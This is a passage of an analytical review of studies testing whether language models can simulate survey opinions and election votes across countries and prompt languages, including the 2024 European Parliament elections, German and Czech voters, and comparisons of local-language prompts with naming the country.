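Qu and Wang conclude that the model does better in Western, English-speaking and developed countries, but only the correlation with being Western is statistically significant. Kappa had a correlation of 0.971 with being Western, 0.557 with being developed and 0.101 with being English-speaking. With six countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual test of significance. The researchers classed only the United States and Sweden as Western, so the 0.971 correlation mainly reflects that these two did far better than the other four.

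South Africa had the lowest score although its prompts were in English, so understanding the question can't have been the main obstacle there. Sweden had one of the highest scores with prompts in Swedish. The result for language was weak, but the researchers counted South Africa as English-speaking, while most South Africans speak another language at home. A different classification would have given language a larger role.

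The comparison also rests on a single question, and the answer is hard to predict from age or education. In a test limited to Americans who had chosen one of the two priorities, kappa was 0.270 when the prompt included attitudes and behavior, such as confidence in environmental organizations, and zero when it did not. Part of the difference between countries may therefore come from how strongly those attitudes correlate with the answer in each country, which would limit any method of prediction.

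If poor command of a language were the main cause of inaccurate simulations, models with better command of it should simulate opinions more accurately. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with three of Google's Gemma 2 models and three OpenAI models. They measured language ability with standard tests, such as reading comprehension and the Brazilian bar exam.

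To measure cultural fit, they asked each model to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens on a topic and to summarize the ten opinions. The prompt named no country, so its language was the only clue to who the citizens were. Another model labeled each opinion as for or against. The researchers then correlated the share in favor with the share in the real population across topics from the WVS and its European counterpart.

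Gemma models with better language ability had better cultural fit in all four languages, but for the OpenAI models this held only in English. The OpenAI models showed no significant relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more capable ones fitted worse. Even the best correlations were only around 0.4. With three models per family, one unusual model can change the direction of a result, so the Dutch finding is not strong evidence that better language ability reduces cultural fit. But the study does show that a model's test scores in a language are a poor guide to how well it represents the people who speak it.

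The lean toward American opinion didn't follow the amount of text either. Five of the six models matched American values better than local ones when prompted in Dutch, three did in Danish and none did in Portuguese. Danish has about a quarter as many speakers as Dutch, so if less text led to more American answers, Danish should have produced more of them than Dutch. But all four languages in the comparison have far more text than Hausa or Shona, and the amount could matter a great deal among languages with little text and hardly at all among those with plenty.

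The strongest predictor of cultural fit was consistency, meaning how similar a model's answers were when the researchers reworded the prompt. This is partly a statistical effect, because random variation in a model's answers lowers their correlation with any population's answers. Inconsistency is therefore another possible explanation for errors in low-resource languages. If a model's answers in those languages are less stable, they will look less accurate even if the model is no more biased.

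### Evidence from 2026

Recent studies cover more countries, but they relate accuracy to wealth and internet access rather than to the number of websites in a language. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine open models simulated the answers of groups from 59 countries to 160 WVS questions. Most models were more accurate for countries with higher income per person, more internet use and better-rated government. Accuracy was high for Australia, North America and Europe, and low for Egypt, Jordan and Iraq.

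The prompts in this comparison were all in English, so trouble reading the local language can't explain the gap. The models either have less information about these populations or fail to use the information they have. The low accuracy for Egypt, Jordan and Iraq is also hard to explain by the amount of text alone, since Arabic has far more online text than the smallest languages in Kazemi's study.

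More than 95 percent of Iraqis said in the survey that they trust their family completely, compared with about 60 percent of Americans. GLM-4-9B, the most accurate of the nine models, estimated around 40 percent for both. Jian and colleagues interpret this as a shift toward American opinion, and on more than half of the questions the model's Iraqi answers were closer to the American survey than to the Iraqi one. But 40 percent is also far too low for Americans. This is an extreme case of compression, because the model reproduced neither the near-unanimous Iraqi answer nor the difference between the countries.

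The relationship with wealth and internet access can be much weaker than in the Columbia figures. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that internet access accounted for 8 to 24 percent of the variance in error between countries, and income per person for 11 to 27 percent, depending on the model. These figures don't refute the 44 and 72 percent, because the study covers only one topic and internet access differs from the amount of online text in a language. But they are based on average absolute error, which doesn't change when a scale is reversed, so they make it more plausible that the 50 percent rule inflated the earlier numbers.

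The language of a question can affect accuracy even when the population stays the same. *LKValues* (2026), a test of judgments about Sri Lankan values, found that Sinhala greatly limited models' performance. On the values with the widest gaps between the two languages, models were substantially more accurate in English. Some of the errors in Kazemi's low-resource languages may also have come from the prompt language rather than from a lack of information about the population.

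Another part of the study by Jian and colleagues comes closest to an experiment on the effect of text. They gave the same instruction training to Meta's Llama 2 and to versions of it that other developers had trained further on text in Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish, then compared the models. If a shortage of text causes the errors, the extra text should reduce them.

The added text raised average accuracy slightly for all six languages. The increase for Arabic was about 1.6 percent, or about 0.01 on a score of around 0.64. By comparison, the standard chat version of Llama 2 had a gap of 0.11 between its best and worst countries. Accuracy rose by 3.4 percent for Morocco but fell by 1.2 percent for Jordan, although both countries' results came from the same Arabic training. The test is better evidence of cause than any correlation between countries, and it suggests that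 text plays some part. But it used a small model from 2023 and added the text late, so it doesn't establish how a model trained on balanced text from the start would perform.

Post-training offers a different explanation. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared the variation in simulated and real answers in 12 countries. Answers from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B varied 22 percent more than people's. After instruction tuning, the first stage of post-training, the variation fell to 59 percent of the human level, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. A gap between WEIRD (broadly, rich Western) countries and the rest also opened during post-training. The amount of pre-training text can't fully explain a gap that opens afterward, although it may determine which countries lose the most.

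A comparison of averages like Kazemi's would miss this loss of spread. But the pattern may not hold for every model. In the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B, Ziaei found only a small gap between the two groups of countries at every stage of training.

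## Predicting the 2024 European Parliament elections

In most of the tests so far, the right answers were public before developers trained the models. The World Values Survey publishes its results, and papers and news articles repeat them. A model can therefore answer accurately because the results were in its training data, even if it can't work out what a population thinks. Having a model predict an election that hasn't happened yet rules this out.

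The European Parliament elections of June 2024 made it possible to test language models' predictions in 27 countries at once. In *United in Diversity?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) asked language models how 26,047 real people would vote and compared the totals with the official results. Official results have no sampling error, and because people vote in secret, an interviewer's presence can't affect their choices.

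### How the forecast worked

The 26,047 people were eligible voters who had answered Eurobarometer 99.4, an EU-wide opinion survey, in May and June 2023. The researchers turned each person's answers into a persona prompt. In one prompt, they told the model that the year was 2024 and that it was an eligible voter living in Germany, and they listed the competing parties. They described the voter as a 28-year-old upper-middle-class woman who had a university education and a job and lived in a big city. She was very interested in politics, placed herself left of center, tended to trust the EU and wanted it to make more of the decisions. They then asked whether she would vote and for which party, and requested only a party name or "No" as the answer.

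A shorter version left out the four attitudes (political interest, left-right position, trust in the EU and views on EU integration). The researchers used English prompts for all 27 countries and added German, French, Polish, Swedish and Slovak prompts for the countries where most people speak those languages. They weighted the answers so that each country's sample resembled its population, then calculated turnout and vote shares separately.

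GPT-4-Turbo, the main model, made its predictions before the election. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, after the vote, but its training text ended in December 2023 and so could not have included the result. The third model, Mistral 7B, could not do the task. It often answered that the vote was difficult to predict, or did not follow the instruction to be brief and stopped before naming a party.

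### Turnout and vote shares

With the full English prompts, GPT-4-Turbo predicted an average turnout of 83 percent, while the actual average across countries was 49 percent. Even a perfect simulation of these respondents would probably have overestimated turnout, because people who agree to an interview are more likely to vote, and some who say they will vote don't. These two effects are unlikely to explain the whole 34-point gap.

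Predicted turnout also varied less between countries than actual turnout did, another case of compression. This alone makes the model appear to have better information about some countries than others. The European Parliament's *Turnout by country* (2024) gives 89.01 percent for Belgium, where voting is compulsory, and 56.25 percent for Austria. A model that predicted 83 percent everywhere would miss Belgium by 6 points and Austria by 27, even though it used no information about either country. GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate where turnout was high, but compulsory voting made no difference to its predictions.

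The model correctly predicted the winner in 11 of the 27 countries. On average, it put only 8 percent of a country's parties in the correct rank, and in at least half of the countries it ranked none correctly. Its predicted vote shares were off by 7 to 15 percentage points on average. Sampling error can't explain misses of that size, because with about 965 respondents per country it would be around 2.5 points in either direction for a party with 20 percent of the vote.

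The German prompt named nine parties and mentioned several smaller ones. A forecast that gave each of the nine 10 percent of the vote, and the smaller ones 10 percent together, would have missed the German result by about 6 points on average. In a country with that many parties, a forecast that misses by an average of 7 points is less accurate than an even split.

The average miss also depends on how many parties there are. If a forecast puts a share *m* of all votes on the wrong party, the average error across *N* parties is:

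average error = 2*m* / *N*

The factor of 2 accounts for each misplaced vote making one party's share too high and another's too low. A forecast that misplaces 40 percent of the votes is off by an average of 16 points per party in a country with five parties, but 8 points in a country with ten. So part of the range from 7 to 15 may reflect the number of parties rather than how well the model predicts each country's vote.

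The errors were larger for parties that were neither green nor left-wing. In Germany, the model underestimated support for the far right, according to LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024).

Removing the four attitudes made the predictions even worse, whatever the language of the prompt. A prompt that includes a real person's left-right position already contains some of the target population's actual opinion, so the model doesn't have to supply it. Using only demographic traits is therefore a stricter test of what the model has learned about a population. It is also closer to how a company would want to use simulated opinion, because collecting detailed attitude data from thousands of people already costs most of what a survey would.

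### Why Eastern Europe had larger errors

Predictions of both turnout and vote shares were better for Western countries with widely used languages than for Eastern European countries with Slavic languages. Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern, with larger errors than GPT-4-Turbo for turnout and smaller errors for vote shares.

Trouble reading Polish or Slovak can't have caused this, because the comparison used English prompts for every country. But the models may have learned less about these countries because there is less text in their languages.

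But the EU countries where most people speak a Slavic language also differ from the others in other ways. All six are formerly communist, and all six had turnout below the EU average in 2024. A model that overestimates turnout everywhere will make its largest errors in countries with low turnout. Green parties are also weaker in most of Eastern Europe than in Germany or the Netherlands, so a model that leans equally toward green and left-wing parties in every country would make larger errors in the east. Both kinds of error could occur even if the model knew as much about Eastern Europeans as about other Europeans.

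Even a model that simulates a country's opinions well could predict its election badly, because elections add problems that values surveys don't have. To predict a vote, a model has to estimate what a person wants, which parties offer it and whether that person will vote. Some people vote strategically, for example to avoid wasting a vote on a party that may not win a seat. Party systems can also change quickly. The German prompt listed the BSW, a party founded in January 2024 that won about 6 percent of the German vote five months later. The survey respondents described their attitudes before the party existed, and the models' training data contained little or no text about it.

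### English compared with the local language

To isolate the effect of language, the researchers kept the personas the same and translated the prompt. Local-language prompts generally made GPT-4-Turbo's turnout predictions worse. In Poland, where the predictions from English prompts were already bad, the prompt's language made no difference.

English prompts gave better vote-share predictions for Germany and Sweden, while French and Polish prompts gave slightly better ones for France and Poland. This pattern doesn't match the divide between east and west or the amount of text in each language, since German and French are both among the most common languages online and their results went in opposite directions. Llama 3.1 did worse overall with local-language prompts, which von der Heyde and colleagues attribute to its limited multilingual abilities.

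The study found evidence that prompt language affects turnout predictions, with English prompts usually more accurate, but it found no consistent effect on predicted vote shares. A user simulating Polish voters can't expect to fix the errors by translating the prompt into Polish.

### German voters in 2017

An earlier study by three members of the same team, *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024), compared predictions with individual votes, which the European test could not do. It built personas from 1,905 people who had told a national election survey how they voted in the 2017 German election. These personas had more political detail than the European ones, including the party each person identified with and how strongly, and their views on immigration and income inequality. Each persona was a first-person description in German, which GPT-3.5 completed five times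 with a vote.

Only 46 percent of the predictions matched the person's reported vote. The model predicted too many votes for the Greens and the Left and too few for the FDP, a free-market liberal party, and the far-right AfD. Its totals for the two largest parties, the center-right CDU/CSU and the center-left SPD, were about right.

The model had many options to choose from, but its prompts usually included a strong hint, the party the respondent identified with. The survey data show that most people who identify with a party also vote for it. Predicting that they all do would have matched about 55 percent of the whole sample, even if every prediction for people without a party was wrong. The model matched only 46 percent, although it relied heavily on the same information.

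A statistical model fitted to the survey answers, using the same traits, matched 62 percent. It had the advantage of learning from actual votes in this survey, but its success shows that the traits contained information GPT-3.5 didn't use. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. A method scores high for a party only if it finds most of that party's voters and is right about most of the people it assigns to that party.

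| Party | Voted for it (%) | Identified with it (%) | F1, GPT-3.5 | F1, statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 26.9 | 28.9 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| SPD | 18.0 | 19.0 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Greens | 11.7 | 10.1 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Left | 9.9 | 8.6 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| FDP | 10.3 | 5.3 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| AfD | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

GPT-3.5 did worst on the FDP and the AfD, whose voters outnumbered the people who identified with them about two to one. It also had trouble with people whose prompts named no party. It missed some connections between attitudes and votes. People who wanted less immigration were less likely to vote Green in both the survey and the simulation, but they were more likely to vote AfD only in the survey. The model also added connections that the survey did not show. For example, it made East Germans more likely to vote for the Left or the AfD, matching a stereotype,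 but living in the east had no such effect in the survey after controlling for other traits.

Whether the model overestimated or underestimated non-voting depends on the benchmark. It predicted that 16.5 percent would not vote, which was higher than the 11 percent in the survey but lower than the share in the actual election, when about 24 percent of eligible Germans did not vote.

This study can't show whether the prompt language or the country affects predictions, because it had no English prompts for comparison and tested only Germany. American studies are a poor comparison, since guessing between two main parties is much easier than guessing among six.

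The lean toward the Greens and the Left may instead come from the model. The version of GPT-3.5 in this study was text-davinci-003, which also leaned liberal in the American test by Santurkar and colleagues. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) ran simulated elections with newer models, without describing a voter, and found that the leftward lean known from American elections extended to the European ones it covered. A lean that appears in several countries is hard to attribute to the German language or to a lack of German text.

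### Czech voters in 2021

A Czech study seems to contradict the poor results for Slavic countries. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) simulated the 2021 Czech parliamentary election with 3,880 survey respondents and four OpenAI models. The prompts, all in Czech, described each person by ten traits, such as age, education, district, income and interest in politics, but gave no party or left-right position.

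The best models missed the official vote shares by an average of about 2.5 points, similar to the last polls before the election. By the formula above, with nine party categories, this means the models assigned about 11 percent of the votes to the wrong party. An average miss of 7 points would mean about 32 percent.

The researchers asked each model for the probability that a person voted and the probability that they chose each party if they did, rather than for a single party. Someone with a 60 percent chance of voting and a 50 percent chance of choosing the populist party ANO if they voted added 0.3 votes to ANO's total. This keeps uncertainty that a single answer would lose, but it did not work for every model. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest version of GPT-4.1, gave 61 percent of the respondents no chance of having voted, in an election with a turnout of about 65 percent.

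The election took place in October 2021, before the models' training text ended in October 2023 or June 2024. Neruda and colleagues tested for memorization by asking the models directly for the result. GPT-4.1 was off by only 0.5 points on average, far closer than any simulation. The models therefore didn't need the personas to get the national result right, so the simulations' low error is weak evidence that they could have worked it out from the personas' traits.

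The researchers argue that the personas add structure that a remembered national total lacks. In GPT-4o's simulation, personas likely to vote for the center-right alliance were also likely to vote for the liberal alliance (a correlation of 0.76) and unlikely to vote for ANO. A separate study that tracked real voters found that about 370,000 switched from one of these alliances to the other late in the campaign, but almost none switched between the liberal alliance and ANO.

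This is better evidence that the model has learned something about Czech society, but it could still be reproducing memorized text. The paper describes the models as having no access to electoral statistics, which is true of the prompts but not of the training text. Czech newspapers also explained at length which groups had voted for whom. Neruda and colleagues call elections an unusually favorable case for this reason.

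The study shows that prompts in a Slavic language don't prevent a model from producing accurate totals for a past election. Like the German study, it used one country and one language, so it isn't evidence of a language effect or a country effect. Its low error could come from the models having memorized the result, from asking for probabilities or from using newer models. Running the same method in both Czech and English on the Czech election of October 2025 would help to separate these explanations, because that election took place after the training text of all four models ended.

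## Changing the language compared with naming the country

Neither the European election study nor the 2023 GlobalOpinionQA test found that translating the prompt reliably improved accuracy. By contrast, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) report in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* that a local-language prompt helped in over 82 percent of 240 comparisons.

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, another large study, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) used many of the same survey questions but reached a different conclusion. They found that naming the country helped more than changing the language, and that doing both was no better than naming the country in English. The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest.

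### The evidence for local-language prompts

Liu and colleagues gave 144 opinion questions from the WVS to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. They asked each model what percentage of people would choose each answer, and scored the percentages with the Wasserstein version of the alignment score. They chose ten countries where the WVS had interviewed all respondents in a single language: China, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Vietnam, Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay.

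For each country they wrote three prompts, one with no country named, one that named the country, and one that named it and also gave its real survey results on five questions. (Researchers call a prompt with worked examples a few-shot prompt.) They ran each prompt in English and in the local language. Three prompts, eight models and ten countries make 240 comparisons between the two languages. These are the scores for China:

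| Prompt | GPT-5, English | GPT-5, Chinese | All eight models, English | All eight models, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.812 | 0.837 |
| Country named | 0.895 | 0.898 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| Country named, with five real results | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.860 | 0.877 |

For GPT-5, naming China in an English prompt raised the score by 0.060, while switching to Chinese without naming the country raised it by 0.025. When the prompt already named China, switching to Chinese added only 0.003. GPT-5's results alone would support Rigouts Terryn and Bulté.

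Averaged across the eight models, however, using Chinese and naming the country each added about 0.024 on their own, and using Chinese still added about 0.024 when the country was already named. On a question with four options, that increase is equivalent to moving 7 percent of the answers one step closer to the correct distribution.

The other countries show a similar split between GPT-5 and the average. GPT-5 gained more from the country name than from the local language in at least seven of the ten. In Brazil, adding Portuguese to the country prompt lowered its score from 0.898 to 0.888. But across all eight models, the two methods did about equally well on average. The local language did better for Japan (0.864 against 0.853) and Vietnam (0.837 against 0.815), and the country name did slightly better for South Korea and Chile. Some models seem to need the language as an additional cue,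 while GPT-5 usually gets most of the same benefit from the country name.

### What the real survey results add

The five real results raised the average score for China from 0.836 to 0.860, almost exactly as much as translating the country prompt did. Combining the two gave 0.877, which suggests they supplied at least partly different information. For Germany, the score with an English prompt fell slightly when the real results were included, from 0.861 to 0.858, but with a German prompt and the real results it reached 0.890.

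Part of the benefit may come from replacing misleading numbers with real results. All the prompts contained five examples to show the model how to format its answer. In the prompts without real results, the percentages in these examples were invented. In one example, 35 percent of people had no trust at all in people they know personally. The researchers told the models not to follow these numbers, but the models may have done so anyway.

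Liu and colleagues tested other invented percentages, and the pattern of high and low scores across countries barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.97. But the correlations would stay high even if the invented numbers lowered every country's score by the same amount, so this check can't rule out that effect.

### What the significance tests compare

The 82 percent figure counts any increase, however small. It includes GPT-5's simulation of Germans with the country named, where using German raised the score from 0.9129 to 0.9130.

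The paper's tables mark many of the combined prompts as statistically significant, but the tests seem to compare each score with the plain English prompt that names no country. With the five real results for China in the prompt, for example, Llama 3's score fell from 0.8666 to 0.8652 when the prompt changed to Chinese, yet both scores are marked significant. The mark therefore shows that the whole combination beat the plain prompt, whether or not Chinese added anything.

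The tests isolate the effect of language only where no country was named. In those 80 comparisons, using the local language raised the score 64 times, 28 of them significantly, and lowered it 16 times, never significantly. GPT-5's increase from 0.835 to 0.860 in China was not significant on its own. Still, 64 increases out of 80 would be very unlikely if language had no effect, even allowing for the dependence between comparisons that use the same questions.

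The study also lacks a control in which the prompt is in a language that doesn't match the country. If a German prompt improved the score for China as much as a Chinese one did, the benefit would come from not using English, or from a change in how the model distributes its percentages, rather than from anything the model associates with Chinese speakers.

### The evidence for naming the country

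Rigouts Terryn and Bulté included such a control. They gave ten models released by early 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, 63 survey items, 39 from the WVS and 24 from Hofstede's survey. They used 11 languages, each paired with one country, and native speakers corrected the translations. They ran four versions of each prompt 12 times each, collecting 332,640 responses.

The researchers discarded the prompt that gave the model no perspective, because models then switched between answering as a person and answering as an AI. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important and sometimes as not at all important, the latter because an AI doesn't need any. Of the three remaining prompts, one asked in the local language for the answer of "a human". The other two asked for the answer of a person of a specific nationality, such as a Chinese person, one in the local language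 and the other in English.

The researchers then measured agreement with the surveys in two ways. One took a single question and checked whether the model's answers rose and fell across the 11 countries as people's answers did. The other took a single country and checked whether the model rated the same things high and low as its people did. Both used correlations, averaged here over all ten models:

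| What the correlation compares | Local language only | Country named in English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, on one WVS question | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Countries, on one Hofstede dimension | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| WVS questions, within one country | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

For differences between countries, naming the country in English was clearly best, and adding the local language made the result worse. This was true of all ten models on both surveys. For the pattern of answers within a country, naming the country and using the local language together was as good as naming the country in English, or very slightly better.

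On the WVS questions, using the local language made the answers vary between countries almost as much as naming the country did, but the variation matched the differences between real populations less well. Even the best prompts failed on some subjects. Models matched the differences between countries well on the importance of religion and on sex before marriage, but on the importance of politics their answers tended to run in the opposite direction from people's.

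The researchers tested whether the right language matters by comparing each target prompt with the prompts meant for the other ten countries. Using the right language raised the correlation with the opinions of a country's people by 0.08 on average, half as much as naming the country did (0.16). But for Russian opinions, the correlation was 0.10 lower with prompts in Russian than with prompts in the other languages.

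The models did as well or better in English, which is more surprising because the local-language prompts had the advantage of using the questions that people had answered. The English questions were somewhat different. Where the English wording is "casual sex", the German questionnaire asks about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic one asks about sex outside marriage.

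One possible reason is that the model's information about a country isn't tied to that country's language. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies patterns of internal activity that make answers more local, and reports that adding a single pattern has this effect across languages. If an English country name can activate such a pattern, translation adds less.

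### How far the two studies agree

An alignment score for a single country has more in common with the within-country correlation than with the correlation across countries. On that basis the studies mostly agree. The table shows four countries that both of them covered, with the average for all of each study's models:

| | Liu: language only | Liu: country in English | Liu: both | Rigouts Terryn: language only | Rigouts Terryn: country in English | Rigouts Terryn: both |
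|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Japan | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Brazil | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.879 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Germany | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

For China, Japan and Brazil, both studies got their best results from prompts that named the country and used the local language. The studies conflict only on Germany, where adding German to the country prompt helped in one and hurt in the other. *LLMs and Cultural Values* shows almost no average benefit from adding the local language across its 11 countries, because losses in countries such as Germany, Russia and Egypt offset gains in countries such as China and Turkey.

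The remaining disagreement is about differences between countries, which Liu and colleagues did not measure in this experiment. A prompt can improve the score for every country and still produce the wrong differences between them. Suppose 40 percent of people agree with a statement in country T and 60 percent in country U, and a model prompted in English estimates 20 percent for both. If local-language prompts change the estimates to 35 percent for T and 30 percent for U, both are closer to the truth, but they put the countries in the wrong order.

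Someone simulating a single country should name it, and can try adding the local language if they have real answers to check the results against. Someone comparing countries will probably do better with English throughout, because each translation introduces differences unrelated to opinion.

### A pull toward four countries

The models had a more general bias whatever language the prompt used and whichever country it named. Their answers mostly resembled those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The table shows the correlation between the models' answers and those of real people when the prompt named one of five other countries in English.

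| Country in the prompt | Its own people | United States | Germany | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Brazil | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| China | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Iran | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Egypt | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

A model told to answer as an Indian person gave answers that had a lot in common with Americans' answers but little with Indians'. Asking in Chinese for a Chinese person's answers raised the correlation with Chinese people's actual answers to 0.53, but the correlation with Japanese people's answers was higher, at 0.82.

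Egypt was the only one of the five that did not show this pull, but the models overshot. Asked for the answer of an Arab person, they gave answers closer to those of Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) than to those of Egyptians. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) points out that a country label can move answers toward a country's measured attitudes or toward what people say about that country. The Egyptian result looks more like the second, with answers reflecting a general idea of a traditional Muslim society. However, the survey had not asked Egyptians about homosexuality, casual sex, prostitution or sex before marriage, so their figures rest on fewer questions and omit some of the most divisive.

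This complicates the idea of a purely English-language bias, because English is not the main language in three of the four countries, and the pull toward Germany was about as strong as the pull toward the United States. An earlier test in English, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), found that models favored the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, a group that includes Germany and the Netherlands but not Japan.

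Japan probably belongs to the group because of its people's opinions rather than the amount of Japanese text. In the surveys, Japanese answers correlate strongly with German, Dutch and American ones, so a model that resembles any of those populations will also resemble the Japanese. The four countries share relatively secular and permissive views. The models rated homosexuality as highly justifiable in most settings, and their ratings varied far less between countries than people's did. The standard deviation between countries was 59 percent of the mean for people, compared with 29 percent for the models when the prompt named the country in English and 10 percent when the language was the only cue.

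Liu's data point to nearly the same countries, though the raw scores obscure this. All the models scored high for the United States, Canada and Chile, but also for Thailand, Mongolia and Slovakia. Countries such as Mongolia and Slovakia score high largely because their people's answers are close to the world average. To correct for this, the researchers compared each model's score with the score the average answer across all surveyed countries would get. For most countries, the world average was the better match. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the world average for Australia, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States, which include all four of Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's countries.

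The evidence counts against a simple pull toward average American opinion, but English training text could still be a cause. People who write in English online are probably less religious than the American public, and many of them are not American. A model trained on their writing could end up close to Dutch opinion without much Dutch text. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also included only one English-speaking country, so their study can't show whether the models would match Britain or Australia even better.

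### Opposite effects in Claude and Gemini

Averages over many models can hide opposite effects. In a 2026 audit, Jeripity Venkata asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or to move abroad when aging parents need support. The prompts were in English or the user's language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models then rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

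When the prompt named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist (p = 0.017) and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist (p = 0.034). GPT-5.4 moved in the same direction as Gemini, but not significantly. Averaged over the three models, the change was only 0.03 points. Naming the country in a local-language prompt had a larger average effect, making the advice 0.20 points more collectivist.

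These shifts are small, and the evidence for each is weak. Neither result meets the p-value threshold of 0.0167 that a common correction for three tests requires. The 0.28-point difference between Claude and Gemini is probably more reliable than either shift alone, but the audit did not test it directly. The audit also relied on Google Translate for its translations and on two judging models that agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58). The judges may rate Hindi replies differently from English ones, but that would tend to move all three models' ratings in the same direction, so it doesn't easily explain opposite shifts.

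The audit's survey benchmark is unreliable, which weakens the inference that the local language made Claude more accurate and Gemini less so. That inference relies on the audit's finding that both models were too individualist for most countries. The benchmark uses WVS question 31 as a measure of obedience, for example, when that question asks whether men make better business executives than women. This casts doubt on the size of the reported gap between the advice and local values, but not on the comparison between languages, which uses no survey data.

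The audit therefore suggests that the same translation can shift two current models' answers in different directions, but it doesn't show which model ends up closer to local opinion. Even if local-language prompts improve one model, researchers can't assume they will improve another.

### Languages that several countries share

Spanish shows another limit of using language as a cue. The WVS surveyed 12 countries in Spanish, and Liu and colleagues tested three of them. When the prompt named no country, Spanish improved the score in 14 of 24 comparisons, close to what chance would produce. In the other seven countries, the local language improved it in 50 of 56 comparisons. The average increase was 0.005 for the three Spanish-speaking countries and 0.019 for the others. Uruguay's score rose only from 0.863 to 0.864.

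Part of the reason is that a Spanish prompt that names no country is the same whether the researcher wants to simulate Argentina, Chile or Uruguay, so it can't produce three different populations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may instead give the average opinion of Spanish-speaking countries, but they did not compare the Spanish answers with that average, and other explanations are possible. Chile already had the highest score of the ten countries with English prompts, which left less room for improvement. South Korea gained only 0.008, about the same as Argentina, although Korean points to far fewer countries than Spanish does.

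Naming the country should solve the problem, and using the shared language adds little once the country is named. Writing the country prompt in Spanish improved its score by about 0.006 on average across the three countries. When the prompt also included Argentina's real results, using Spanish slightly lowered the score.

The audit's results for Mexico fit this explanation. Advice in Spanish averaged 4.05 on the individualism scale when the prompt named no country and 3.52 when the user claimed to be from Mexico. Advice in English averaged almost the same, 3.50, when the user made that claim. For Russian, a language more closely tied to one country, the equivalent claim made almost no difference (4.02 against 4.00). But shared language can't fully explain the results, because naming China changed the advice in Chinese by 0.45 points, nearly as much as naming Mexico changed the advice in Spanish.

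Liu and colleagues excluded countries where the World Values Survey had interviewed people in more than one language, because the national results would mix the language groups. In Singapore, for example, the questionnaire was available in Chinese, English and Malay. Their 82 percent figure therefore covers only countries with a single survey language, and can't show whether a Malay prompt would reproduce the opinions of Malay speakers in Singapore.

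## Why a local-language prompt can lower accuracy

Two experiments found that local-language prompts made simulations less accurate, even though the prompts also named the country. These results conflict with most of Liu's comparisons and with *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), which reports modest accuracy gains in 16 societies.

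### Reactions to a news article in 15 countries

Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024), in *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model*, had GPT-3.5 repeat a psychology experiment with 7,286 participants from 14 European countries and Israel. Each participant read a short article predicting that people would soon have less money to spend. One version gave only the facts, and the others blamed politicians, immigrants or both. Participants then rated five statements from 1 to 7, which showed how far the article had persuaded them and how ready they were to act on it. GPT-3.5 received the article, each participant's demographic traits and their ratings of how disadvantaged they felt, and then rated the same five statements.

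The researchers estimated how far each country differed from the 15-country average on persuasion and on readiness to act. They checked how often GPT-3.5's differences went in the same direction as the real ones. Guessing would be right about half the time. With English prompts that didn't name the country, agreement was 51 percent, and naming the country raised it to 70 percent. Agreement ranged from 100 percent for Italy and 96 percent for Sweden to 26 percent for Austria and 18 percent for Israel.

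Kwok and colleagues then kept the country name in the prompt and changed the language. The model reproduced national differences well in each of the 12 languages they tried, as long as they used the same language for every country. When they prompted for each country in its own main language, agreement was no longer significantly better than chance. Assigning languages to countries at random, so that Poland might get Dutch, also failed. But assigning a language at random to each simulated person worked about as well as using a single language.

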